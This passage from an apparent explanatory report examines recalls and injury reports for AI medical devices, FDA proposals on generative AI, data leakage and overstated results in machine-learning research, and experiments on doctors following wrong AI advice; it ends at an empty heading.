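Faults that weak testing misses may later lead to recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices with the agency's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error (109 recalls), followed by delayed or lost function (44). Another 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which suggests that some recalls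 concerned the equipment around the software rather than the AI.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues describe this as about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. The 43% is a share of recalls, and only 3.4% of AI devices were recalled in their first year.

The comparison figure comes from an earlier study of devices cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017, not from a matched group of similar devices without AI. The difference in dates matters because many AI devices are new. GigHz counts an average of 264 AI authorisations a year from 2023 to 2025, against fewer than two a year from 1995 to 2014. A device cleared in 2023 could not have had a fifth-year recall by November 2024, when Lee and colleagues collected their data. In a list of mostly recent devices, a high share of recalls will be early even if those devices are no more faulty than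 others.

AI devices with no clinical validation in their FDA summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Recalled devices without validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those validated retrospectively and 2.0 for those validated prospectively. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective evaluation, but these averages are not evidence that it prevents more repeat recalls than retrospective evaluation.

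*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found that devices with missing information on clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. It covered 903 devices authorised by the same agency, so many probably appear in both studies and the two findings are not fully independent. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department could not confirm the numbers in Lee and colleagues' study.

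Neither result proves that better testing would have prevented the recalls. Careful companies may both validate their products and build them well. Widely used devices may also be recalled more often because more users find more faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. Large companies may also sell more units and have better systems for tracking complaints.

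### TruDi

It is hard to judge a device from reports of harm, such as those involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery. In one case reported since the manufacturer added machine learning, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In another, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. Two patients allegedly had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

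Both stroke patients sued in Texas. Erin Ralph had her operation in June 2022 and says TruDi misled her surgeon about where his instruments were. Surgeons later removed part of her skull to make room for her swelling brain. The same surgeon operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, and she had a stroke that day. She alleges that Acclarent, the company that sold TruDi, wanted AI in the product as a marketing tool. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still open when it published its investigation in February 2026.

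A report to the FDA may be incomplete, and it may show only that the device was in use when something went wrong. Sinus surgery can damage the skull base or an artery even when the navigation works correctly. To attribute an injury to TruDi, an investigator would need to know where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was.

The injury reports alone are not enough to blame the AI. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Most of the reports allege that the system gave the wrong location for an instrument, which a fault in the older tracking equipment might cause even if the machine learning made no error.

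The rise in reports looks dramatic. Eight reports in about three years without AI is fewer than three a year, and 100 in roughly four years with it is 25 a year. But the number of reports depends on more than the risk of each operation:

reports = operations × risk per operation × share of events reported

Reuters' figures don't include the number of TruDi operations, so the rate of reports per operation could have risen or fallen after the update. In an invented example with 3,000 operations before an update and 50,000 after it, eight reports before and 100 after would mean the reported rate fell from 2.7 to 2.0 per 1,000 operations. With only 6,000 operations after the update, the rate would have risen to 16.7 per 1,000, about six times the old rate.

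The share of events reported can also change, because staff may be more likely to file a report after a lawsuit or a news story. Many events never reach the FDA, so a low count doesn't prove that a device is safe. The reports are still useful as a warning that someone should investigate, and the TruDi reports clearly justify an investigation.

### FDA proposals for generative AI in late 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Devices that use generative AI can give different answers to similar questions and accept almost any input. The agency says on its page for the paper that it is not guidance and changes no policy.

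Under the proposals Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the FDA would judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A tool that only provides information would rank lower on independence than one that acts without supervision. Makers would test a device on standard sets of cases and then confirm that it works in clinical conditions. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's options for this second step include tests on past patient data, shadow deployment and randomised trials. So even under these proposals, many devices would not need an outcome trial.

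The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before devices are sold if they are monitored more closely afterwards. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice, although earlier guidance allows it.

Under a pilot programme called TEMPO, manufacturers can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect data on how their devices perform in real use. The agency plans to admit up to 40 manufacturers and only devices that pose no serious risk, according to Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*. A clinician must supervise the treatment, and patients must give enhanced consent. The FDA has not said in advance how much evidence a device needs to enter the pilot, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO*.

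The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments when the comment period closed on 19 October, according to RAPS's *GenAI: Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supported judging a tool's risk by its independence and consequences, but asked the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Groups representing healthcare providers want developers, not doctors, to be responsible for the tools' safety.

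Senator Bill Cassidy has published a draft bill that would specify which AI health products the FDA oversees and which go to the federal office for health information technology. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The draft is open for comment until 1 December 2026.

If the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it will need better information afterwards than it has on TruDi. The discussion paper suggests repeating the standard tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of a device's output. Reviewing a sample gives an error rate, because the reviewers know how many outputs they checked. It can also catch errors that nobody noticed during care, if the reviewers recognise them.

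## How do false results get into science that relies on machine learning?

A hospital can discover that a model is faulty by running it on new patients. A model in a research paper seldom gets such a test, because its measured accuracy is often the whole finding. Political scientists who report that a model predicts civil wars almost perfectly are making a claim about how predictable wars are, and nobody has to use the model. If they measured its accuracy wrongly, the false claim can stand until another researcher repeats the analysis.

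Data leakage is a common cause of false results. It occurs when training or model selection uses information that would not be available in real use, often from the held-out test set. The test score is then too high. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types of leakage.

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
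| No test set | All 15 papers in a review of family research tested their models on the data that had trained them. |
| Preparing training and test data together | A researcher creates extra copies of rare cases before splitting the data, so copies of one case land on both sides. |
| Choosing features on all the data | In a review of clinical prediction, 48 of 71 papers chose their predictors with the help of the test set. |
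| Duplicates | A toxicology paper had the same records in its training and test data. |
| Illegitimate features | A model used blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure. |
| Training on the future | In a review of software engineering, 11 of 58 papers tested models on data older than some of the training data. |
| Related cases on both sides | A study claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but its test images came from patients in the training data. |
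| Unrepresentative test set | A study of autism diagnosis left out borderline cases, which are the hardest to diagnose. |

The blood-pressure model has the same fault as the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as an input. Whether an input is legitimate depends on what the researchers claim, since antibiotic orders would be reasonable in a program that only counts last year's sepsis cases. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore leave that judgement to people who know the field.

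Leakage is a bigger risk for scientists than for contestants in a modelling competition, where the organisers withhold the test set. A scientist usually has all the data from the start, so doing two ordinary steps in the wrong order can invalidate the test.

### How random numbers can give 84% accuracy

Choosing features too early is an easy mistake because it looks like routine tidying. In this invented example, a researcher has data on 100 people, each labelled "sick" or "healthy" by a coin toss. Each person also has 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain gene is active, and these are set by coin tosses too. Nothing in the data can predict the labels, so any model's true accuracy is 50%.

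On average, a feature matches the label in 50 of the 100 people, with a standard deviation of 5. Among 5,000 features, a few match much more often by luck. The chance that a given feature matches in 65 or more people is about 0.176%, so the expected number of such features is

5,000 × 0.00176 ≈ 9

The researcher keeps these nine features and only then splits the data, with 80 people for training and 20 for testing. The nine features match the label about 66% of the time. This is also true among the 20 test people, because the researcher used their labels to choose the features. The model is a simple vote, which classes a person as sick if at least five of the nine features point that way. Its expected accuracy on the test people is the chance that at least five of nine features are right:

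Σ C(9, k) × 0.66ᵏ × 0.34⁹⁻ᵏ, for k = 5 to 9, ≈ 0.84

The researcher reports an accuracy of 84% on "held-out" data. If the researcher had split the data first and chosen the features using only the 80 training people, the features would have matched the other 20 people's labels only half the time, and the test would have shown the correct accuracy of about 50%.

False results can arise when researchers choose a model's features using the training and test data together, because some features match the outcome by chance in both. More features make the problem worse. In a dataset of 100 people and 50,000 random features, each with a 50% chance of matching any person's outcome, about 88 features would match in at least 65 people. A majority vote among those 88 would be right for more than 99% of the test people, even though none of the features can predict the outcome in new people. Genetic datasets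 can easily be this large. In a review of genomics papers, 23 of 41 had chosen features on training and test data together.

### How many papers are affected?

In the 2022 preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 reviews in which researchers had looked for errors in their own fields. The reviews came from 17 fields and covered 329 affected papers. The published version included 22 reviews but only 294 affected papers, which is consistent with a stricter count of affected papers in two of the reviews. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a review of medical imaging and all 30 in a review of computer security, while the later list counts 16 and 22.

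The latest version of that list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, includes 648 affected papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields. The two researchers last updated the page in May 2024.

Twenty of the 41 reviews include the number of papers examined, and 560 of those 1,014 papers (55%) had errors. This rate can't be generalized to all science that uses machine learning, because people tend to review a literature when they already suspect trouble. The share ranged from 15% in one review of brain imaging to 100% in two small reviews, and 156 of the 560 papers with errors came from a single review of legal research. But most reviewers read the papers without checking the code, so they will have missed errors that aren't visible in the text. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore treat their total as a minimum.

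Their definition of leakage is also broad. It includes unrepresentative test sets, which earlier work did not count as leakage and many people would call a lack of external validation. This makes little difference to the total, because only one of the 41 reviews, with three affected papers, lists an unrepresentative test set as the sole problem.

The 2021 imaging review by Roberts and colleagues examined 62 papers on models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans or predict how the disease will develop. Princeton University's list records missing test sets, duplicates in the training and test data, and unrepresentative samples in these papers. Samples easily become unrepresentative when researchers combine scans from several sources. For example, if the COVID-19 scans came mostly from adults and the others mostly from children, a model could score well by telling adults from children.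 Differences between hospitals' images can also mislead a model, as they did with hip fractures. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that did not generalize to a second hospital for this reason. Because the COVID-19 papers are now old, they are poor evidence about imaging models built since.

### Civil-war prediction

Leakage can also make one method look better than another when it isn't. Several political scientists reported that complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression did. Logistic regression is an older method, and here it used factors such as national income and poverty.

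Kapoor and Narayanan searched this literature and found 124 papers. They narrowed these to the 12 that focused on predicting civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models were superior, and those four were the only ones that contained leakage. All four appeared in top-ten journals in political science and international relations.

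Three of the four errors involved imputation, or filling gaps in the data with estimates. Muchlinski and colleagues filled the gaps in their training and test data together, and two other teams wrongly reused a dataset with its gaps already filled. Estimates made from the whole dataset can carry information about the outcome into the test set. The fourth team's model used variables that were close substitutes for civil war. The leakage affected logistic regression too, but it helped the complex models more because they are better at fitting weak patterns, including false ones.

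After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead in AUROC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Political scientists had built the older logistic regression models to explain past wars rather than to make predictions.

This result removes the evidence for the four claims, but complex models might still predict wars better with other data. Civil wars are also so rare that the test sets are small, which makes any comparison uncertain. In one of the other eight papers, Blair and Sambanis tested their model on data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. They reported an AUROC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model's lead over four rival models was not statistically significant. Nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models.

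### 450 enzyme predictions

Some false results come from predictions that researchers publish as discoveries before a specialist has checked them. Between 30% and 70% of the proteins in any genome have no known function, so a program that could identify their functions would save biologists a lot of laboratory work. Kim and colleagues published such a program in *Nature Communications*. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, on 22 million enzymes from UniProt, a public database of proteins. The transformer uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict its Enzyme Commission number, a code for the chemical reaction that the enzyme speeds up.

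The model did well on held-out data. The team then applied it to proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli* and reported about 450 new predictions. They tested three of these, picked at random, in the laboratory and reported that all three were correct.

One of the three concerned the gene yciO, which the model had predicted to have the same function as another gene, TsaC. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard, a microbiologist at the University of Florida, had studied yciO more than a decade earlier and knew that this was wrong, as Thomas (2025) recounts in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*. *E. coli* cannot live without TsaC even when it makes extra yciO protein, so yciO cannot do the same job. In the laboratory test, the yciO protein showed some of the expected activity, but it was more than 10,000 times weaker than TsaC's.

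The two genes resemble each other because they share an ancestor. Evolution often duplicates a gene, and one copy then takes on a new function while keeping much of its old sequence. A program that predicts function mainly from sequence will often confuse the two. Biologists avoid this mistake by also considering evidence such as which genes lie nearby and what happens to the organism when a gene is missing.

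In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) then checked each of the more than 450 predictions. According to the counts Thomas gives from their preprint, UniProt already listed 135 of the supposedly new functions, and another 148 were implausibly repetitive, with the same highly specific function assigned to up to 12 different *E. coli* genes. Other predictions contradicted basic facts about the bacterium. The model identified one protein as an enzyme that makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* does not produce. It predicted that another protein, YrhB, makes a compound that biologists attribute to the enzyme QueD. But bacteria with a defective QueD cannot make the compound, so YrhB evidently doesn't make it.

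The 135 predictions already in UniProt may well be correct. They count against the claim of novelty, but they suggest the model is good at assigning known functions to familiar kinds of protein. The 148 repetitive predictions are implausible as a group, though nobody has disproved each one in the laboratory. The two groups make up 283 of about 450 predictions, or 63%.

Three laboratory tests were too few to reveal a problem of this size. If only 37% of the predictions had been correct, three random picks would still all have been correct about 5% of the time:

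0.37³ ≈ 0.05

Even three successes out of three would barely have ruled out that most of the predictions were wrong, and one of the three was a mistake.

Thomas mentions signs of leakage in the held-out test too. Even without leakage, that test could not reveal the problem either, because its proteins had known functions, while the *E. coli* proteins that interested the team did not. A model trained on labelled examples can only choose among the labels it has seen, so it will assign one of them, often a common one, even to a protein whose function is truly unknown. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly fail to make new predictions, and they want models to report how uncertain each prediction is. Until models do this, wrong labels may enter databases such as UniProt, where they can become training data for the next model.

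### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic compounds from powders. In November 2023 its developers reported in *Nature* that it had produced 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the current version of that article, describes the process. The researchers used the Materials Project database to choose compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes proposed the ingredients and the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them for four hours and X-rayed the product. If the target compound made up less than half of the product, another program proposed a new recipe.

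The dispute is about the X-ray step. A powdered crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, producing a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. In a mixture, the patterns of the components overlap. To identify a compound, chemists calculate the pattern for a proposed structure and adjust the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible, a method called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab used neural networks for this.

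Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the analysis on social media soon after the article appeared. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then checked the results with several colleagues. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They examined 43 products, the 41 in the original claim and two that the A-Lab researchers had obtained with extra work by hand. They listed four kinds of error for the 36 counted as full successes.

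| Error | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The fit used a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| A known disordered version existed, and nothing showed that the product had the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound was already known | 3 |

Some products had several of these errors, and 35 of the 36 had at least one.

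The most common error involves disordered crystals, in which two metals such as magnesium and nickel share the same positions at random. In an ordered crystal, each metal has its own regularly repeating positions. Disorder is common in real materials but hard to calculate, so the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A compound that chemists have long known in its disordered form can therefore look new if the database has only an ordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues think this happened with about two-thirds of the claimed successes.

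One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide and one of the two products that needed extra work by hand. The predicted ordered structure should produce a peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern has none. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide are also known to mix in any proportion. The spacing of the atoms in such a mixture changes steadily from 4.2140 ångströms for pure magnesium oxide to 4.1718 for pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The A-Lab's product had a spacing of 4.2031, so nickel's share of the metal atoms should be

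(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

This is close to the one in four that the formula Mg₃NiO₄ requires. The robots' ingredients had apparently combined in the right proportions, but into a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for years.

For some other products, X-rays could not have shown which compound had been made, even with perfect software. X-rays scatter from electrons, and neighbouring elements such as tin and antimony have nearly the same number of them. The ordered and disordered versions of a lead, tin and antimony oxide therefore have almost identical patterns. A known compound of these elements, together with some tin oxide, fitted the A-Lab's pattern well.

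The critics also objected that the A-Lab looked for evidence of the target but did not check whether known compounds could explain the same peaks. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved in either study, told Chemistry World (2024) that the software had wrongly classified variants of one compound as separate new compounds because their compositions differed. She still thought the approach deserved publication in a leading journal.

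For their own analysis, Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they said that others might improve on their fits. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had replied to Palgrave's first criticisms in December 2023 by publishing more data in support of the results. He conceded that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

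*Nature* published a correction on 19 January 2026, and the amended article makes a smaller claim. It reports that the A-Lab made 36 of 57 targets (63%), failed to make 17, and had inconclusive results for four. The researchers repeated the analysis by hand and counted a target as made only if they could not explain the X-ray pattern without it. For the four inconclusive targets, other known compounds could explain the peaks. This meets much of the critics' demand that the A-Lab's developers consider known compounds first.

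The amended article also no longer claims that the materials were new to science. It calls them "new to the lab", meaning that they were not in the training data of the algorithms that proposed the recipes, and says that other researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of them. The word "novel" was removed from the article's original title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*.

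The correction does not vindicate the 36 successes that Leeman and colleagues rejected, because its own 36 are a different group. The critics' group included the two products finished by hand and left out seven of the original 41 that each made up less than half of their sample. The correction also counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so the A-Lab can succeed in making a compound even where the critics are right that it was already known. On current evidence, the A-Lab probably made most of its target compounds, which is a real achievement for a robot in 17 days, but it has not been shown to have discovered any of them.

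The developers of the X-ray software have since changed it to send ambiguous results to a human expert, according to Dairaghi in *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*.

### Why did peer review miss these errors?

Peer reviewers normally judge a paper by its text, which may show no sign of leakage. According to the 2022 preprint, nobody could have found any of the four civil-war errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by examining the code and data. Many journals don't require authors to give these to reviewers, and a reviewer who receives them may need days to rerun the analysis. A leakage checklist would at least make authors state how they split their data, but a reviewer without the code would still have to trust their answers.

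Critics could check the A-Lab's results, by contrast, because its X-ray patterns were in the article's supplementary files. But crystallography specialists had to compare dozens of patterns with known compounds, and Leeman and colleagues' paper runs to 29 pages. A reviewer is unlikely to do that much work for one article.

Few reviewers know both machine learning and the field it is applied to. A machine learning expert who read the enzyme paper would have found a respected type of model, a huge dataset and a standard test on held-out data. It took someone who had worked on yciO to recognise the mistake, and then a team of biologists to check the other predictions. A good test score may also make reviewers less likely to check individual predictions, although none of these cases can show that it did.

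Researchers also have little to gain from such checks. When Thomas compared the two enzyme papers in June 2025, the original had 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention, while the preprint that exposed its errors had received only a fraction of that attention.

Errors that pass peer review can spread widely before anyone corrects them. Researchers had cited a 2020 *Nature* cancer study more than 600 times before anyone discovered leakage in it, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*. The A-Lab correction came almost 26 months after the original article. The summary in an archived copy of the corrected article still makes the old claim of 41 novel compounds, and a later review, *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, repeats the figure.

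## Why do doctors and scientists accept wrong answers from AI?

Examples like the enzyme predictions show that experts sometimes accept wrong output from AI, but not how often or why. Researchers can measure this in experiments by giving people a series of cases with AI advice, making some of the advice wrong on purpose, and comparing people's accuracy when the advice is right with their accuracy when it is wrong. Most of these experiments have used doctors.

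### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Radiologists assign each mammogram to a BI-RADS category, on a standard scale from normal to probable cancer that helps determine what happens next. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to categorise 50 mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

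| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, resisted wrong AI suggestions better than the others did. Only five radiologists were in this group, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

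The inexperienced radiologists' fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because it also includes any accuracy they gained from right ones. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with the radiologists' accuracy without AI. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have categorised 60% of the images correctly (an invented figure), the right suggestions added 20 points and the wrong ones took away 40.

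In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. But the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the effect, because radiologists who see many errors also have more chances to notice that the system is unreliable.

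*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, a pilot study on mammograms, compared radiologists' accuracy with and without AI. They were right in 61% of decisions when they did not consult the AI and in 65% when they did. When they consulted it, their accuracy was 78% if its suggestion was right and 28% if it was wrong. The AI was right 73% of the time, so the gains from right suggestions slightly outweighed the losses from wrong ones.

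These figures can be used to estimate how accurate the AI must be to help at all. If p is the share of suggestions that are right, then

radiologists' accuracy = p × 78% + (1 − p) × 28%

With p = 0.73, this gives 64.5%, close to the measured 65%. With p = 0.66, it gives 61%, which is the radiologists' accuracy without the AI. If the AI's accuracy fell from 73% to below 66% at a new hospital and the radiologists trusted it as before, they would do better without it. External validation often reveals modest drops like this.

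### Does experience protect doctors?

In other experiments, experience protected doctors more fully. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. For very experienced readers, it was 19 both times.

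Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. When the AI underestimated the risk in cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

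The junior residents had some doubts about the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in them was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the senior residents. The senior residents could probably see that the estimates didn't fit the written descriptions, because a description already names what is visible in the image and each wrong estimate was off by at least 33 percentage points. Real images are more ambiguous, which may be why even very experienced radiologists did badly when given wrong suggestions in the mammography study.

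### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*, describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The trial tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the suggestions unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had added errors to the suggestions for three of the six cases.

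Graders who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Doctors offered unchanged suggestions averaged 84.9% and those offered the flawed ones averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

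The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but only three had wrong suggestions. If the other three cases were unaffected, the loss on the three with wrong suggestions was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a wrong suggestion may have been even larger.

In the trial, the course did not make doctors immune to wrong AI answers, but it may have prevented an even larger loss. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning cue on 72 physicians trained in AI, using a similar set of six cases.

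### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The doctors in these experiments never learned whether the advice had been right. On a ward, they may see how their patients fare and could learn from that. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors would learn from seeing patients' outcomes.

Doctors recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 as highly sensitive to an experimental drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug was no more effective in one group than in the other. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

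The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating was 50. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the correct rating was 0.

| | Experiment 1: the drug works | Experiment 2: the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
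| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

The doctors' own decisions kept them from seeing much of the evidence. In the first experiment, the average doctor gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left only three to show what happened without it. In the second, the average doctor saw about 16 recoveries among the "highly sensitive" patients who got the drug. Those recoveries could make the drug seem effective to a doctor who didn't notice that most of the six or seven untreated patients also recovered. Among "less sensitive" patients, the doctors who gave more doses also tended to rate the drug higher.

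The doctors' attitudes to AI made no clear difference to how often they gave the drug. After treating all 60 patients in the first experiment, they still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average.

The AI's classification explains only part of the mistake in the second experiment. Doctors also rated a useless drug at 47 points for patients whom the AI had described as less sensitive. People often credit a treatment with recoveries that would have happened anyway, especially when most patients get better. The AI's contribution is closer to the gap of about 20 points between the two ratings.

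Following the AI was also partly reasonable, because the doctors knew nothing about the invented disease and nobody had told them whether the AI had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully distinguish bias from sensible deference to a classification system. But deference is easier to justify in giving the drug than in the final ratings, which the doctors could have based on what they had seen.

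### Would wrong advice from a person do the same harm?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that results like these show the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A doctor misled by a colleague or a textbook would also make more mistakes, and nobody would call that automation bias. The Pakistani trial can't rule this out, because all its wrong advice came from ChatGPT.

To answer it, researchers need to assign doctors at random to three groups that see the same cases. One group gets no advice, another gets wrong advice labelled as coming from an AI, and the third gets the same wrong advice labelled as coming from a person. Two differences then separate the possible effects:

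harm from wrong information = accuracy without advice − accuracy with a person's wrong advice

extra harm from the AI label = accuracy with a person's wrong advice − accuracy with an AI's wrong advice

In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the physicians were told that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both the radiologists and the doctors from internal and emergency medicine were much more accurate when the advice was right than when it was wrong. The stated source of the advice made no significant difference to their accuracy.

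The radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as much. In the older study of computer aids for breast screening, readers also made extra errors with tools they said they distrusted. Doctors' stated trust in a system is therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on it.

Individual doctors differed widely. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the X-rays that came with wrong advice, and another 28% diagnosed both correctly. Among the other doctors, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. Each doctor saw only two such X-rays, so some of this variation is luck.

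A difference that is not statistically significant may still exist. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials but only correct advice, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. Doctors may therefore sometimes give an AI's advice extra weight, although this study can't show whether they would do the same with wrong advice. In contrast, Vinas and colleagues' earlier experiment suggests that the AI label may not matter, because members of the public showed the same pattern of mistakes when the classification was not explicitly described as an AI's.

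On this evidence, the objection is largely right about the cause. Doctors tend to follow wrong advice in general, and nobody has shown that they follow it much more often when it comes from a machine. But AI advice still carries risks. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for advice, while software can present its answer before they have formed a view. It can also do this for every patient, so an error in one program may mislead many doctors at once.

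Another problem for these experiments is that doctors and AI systems may make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a way to measure this in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some.

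When the AI assistant was wrong, the doctors gave a matching diagnosis in about 56% of the consultations where they could see its suggestion and about 39% of those where they could not. Counting every match as automation bias would therefore overstate the effect of showing the suggestion, which was at most about 17 percentage points and may be due to chance (P = .09). The study was small, and one of its authors works for the assistant's maker.

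### Why wrong advice persuades

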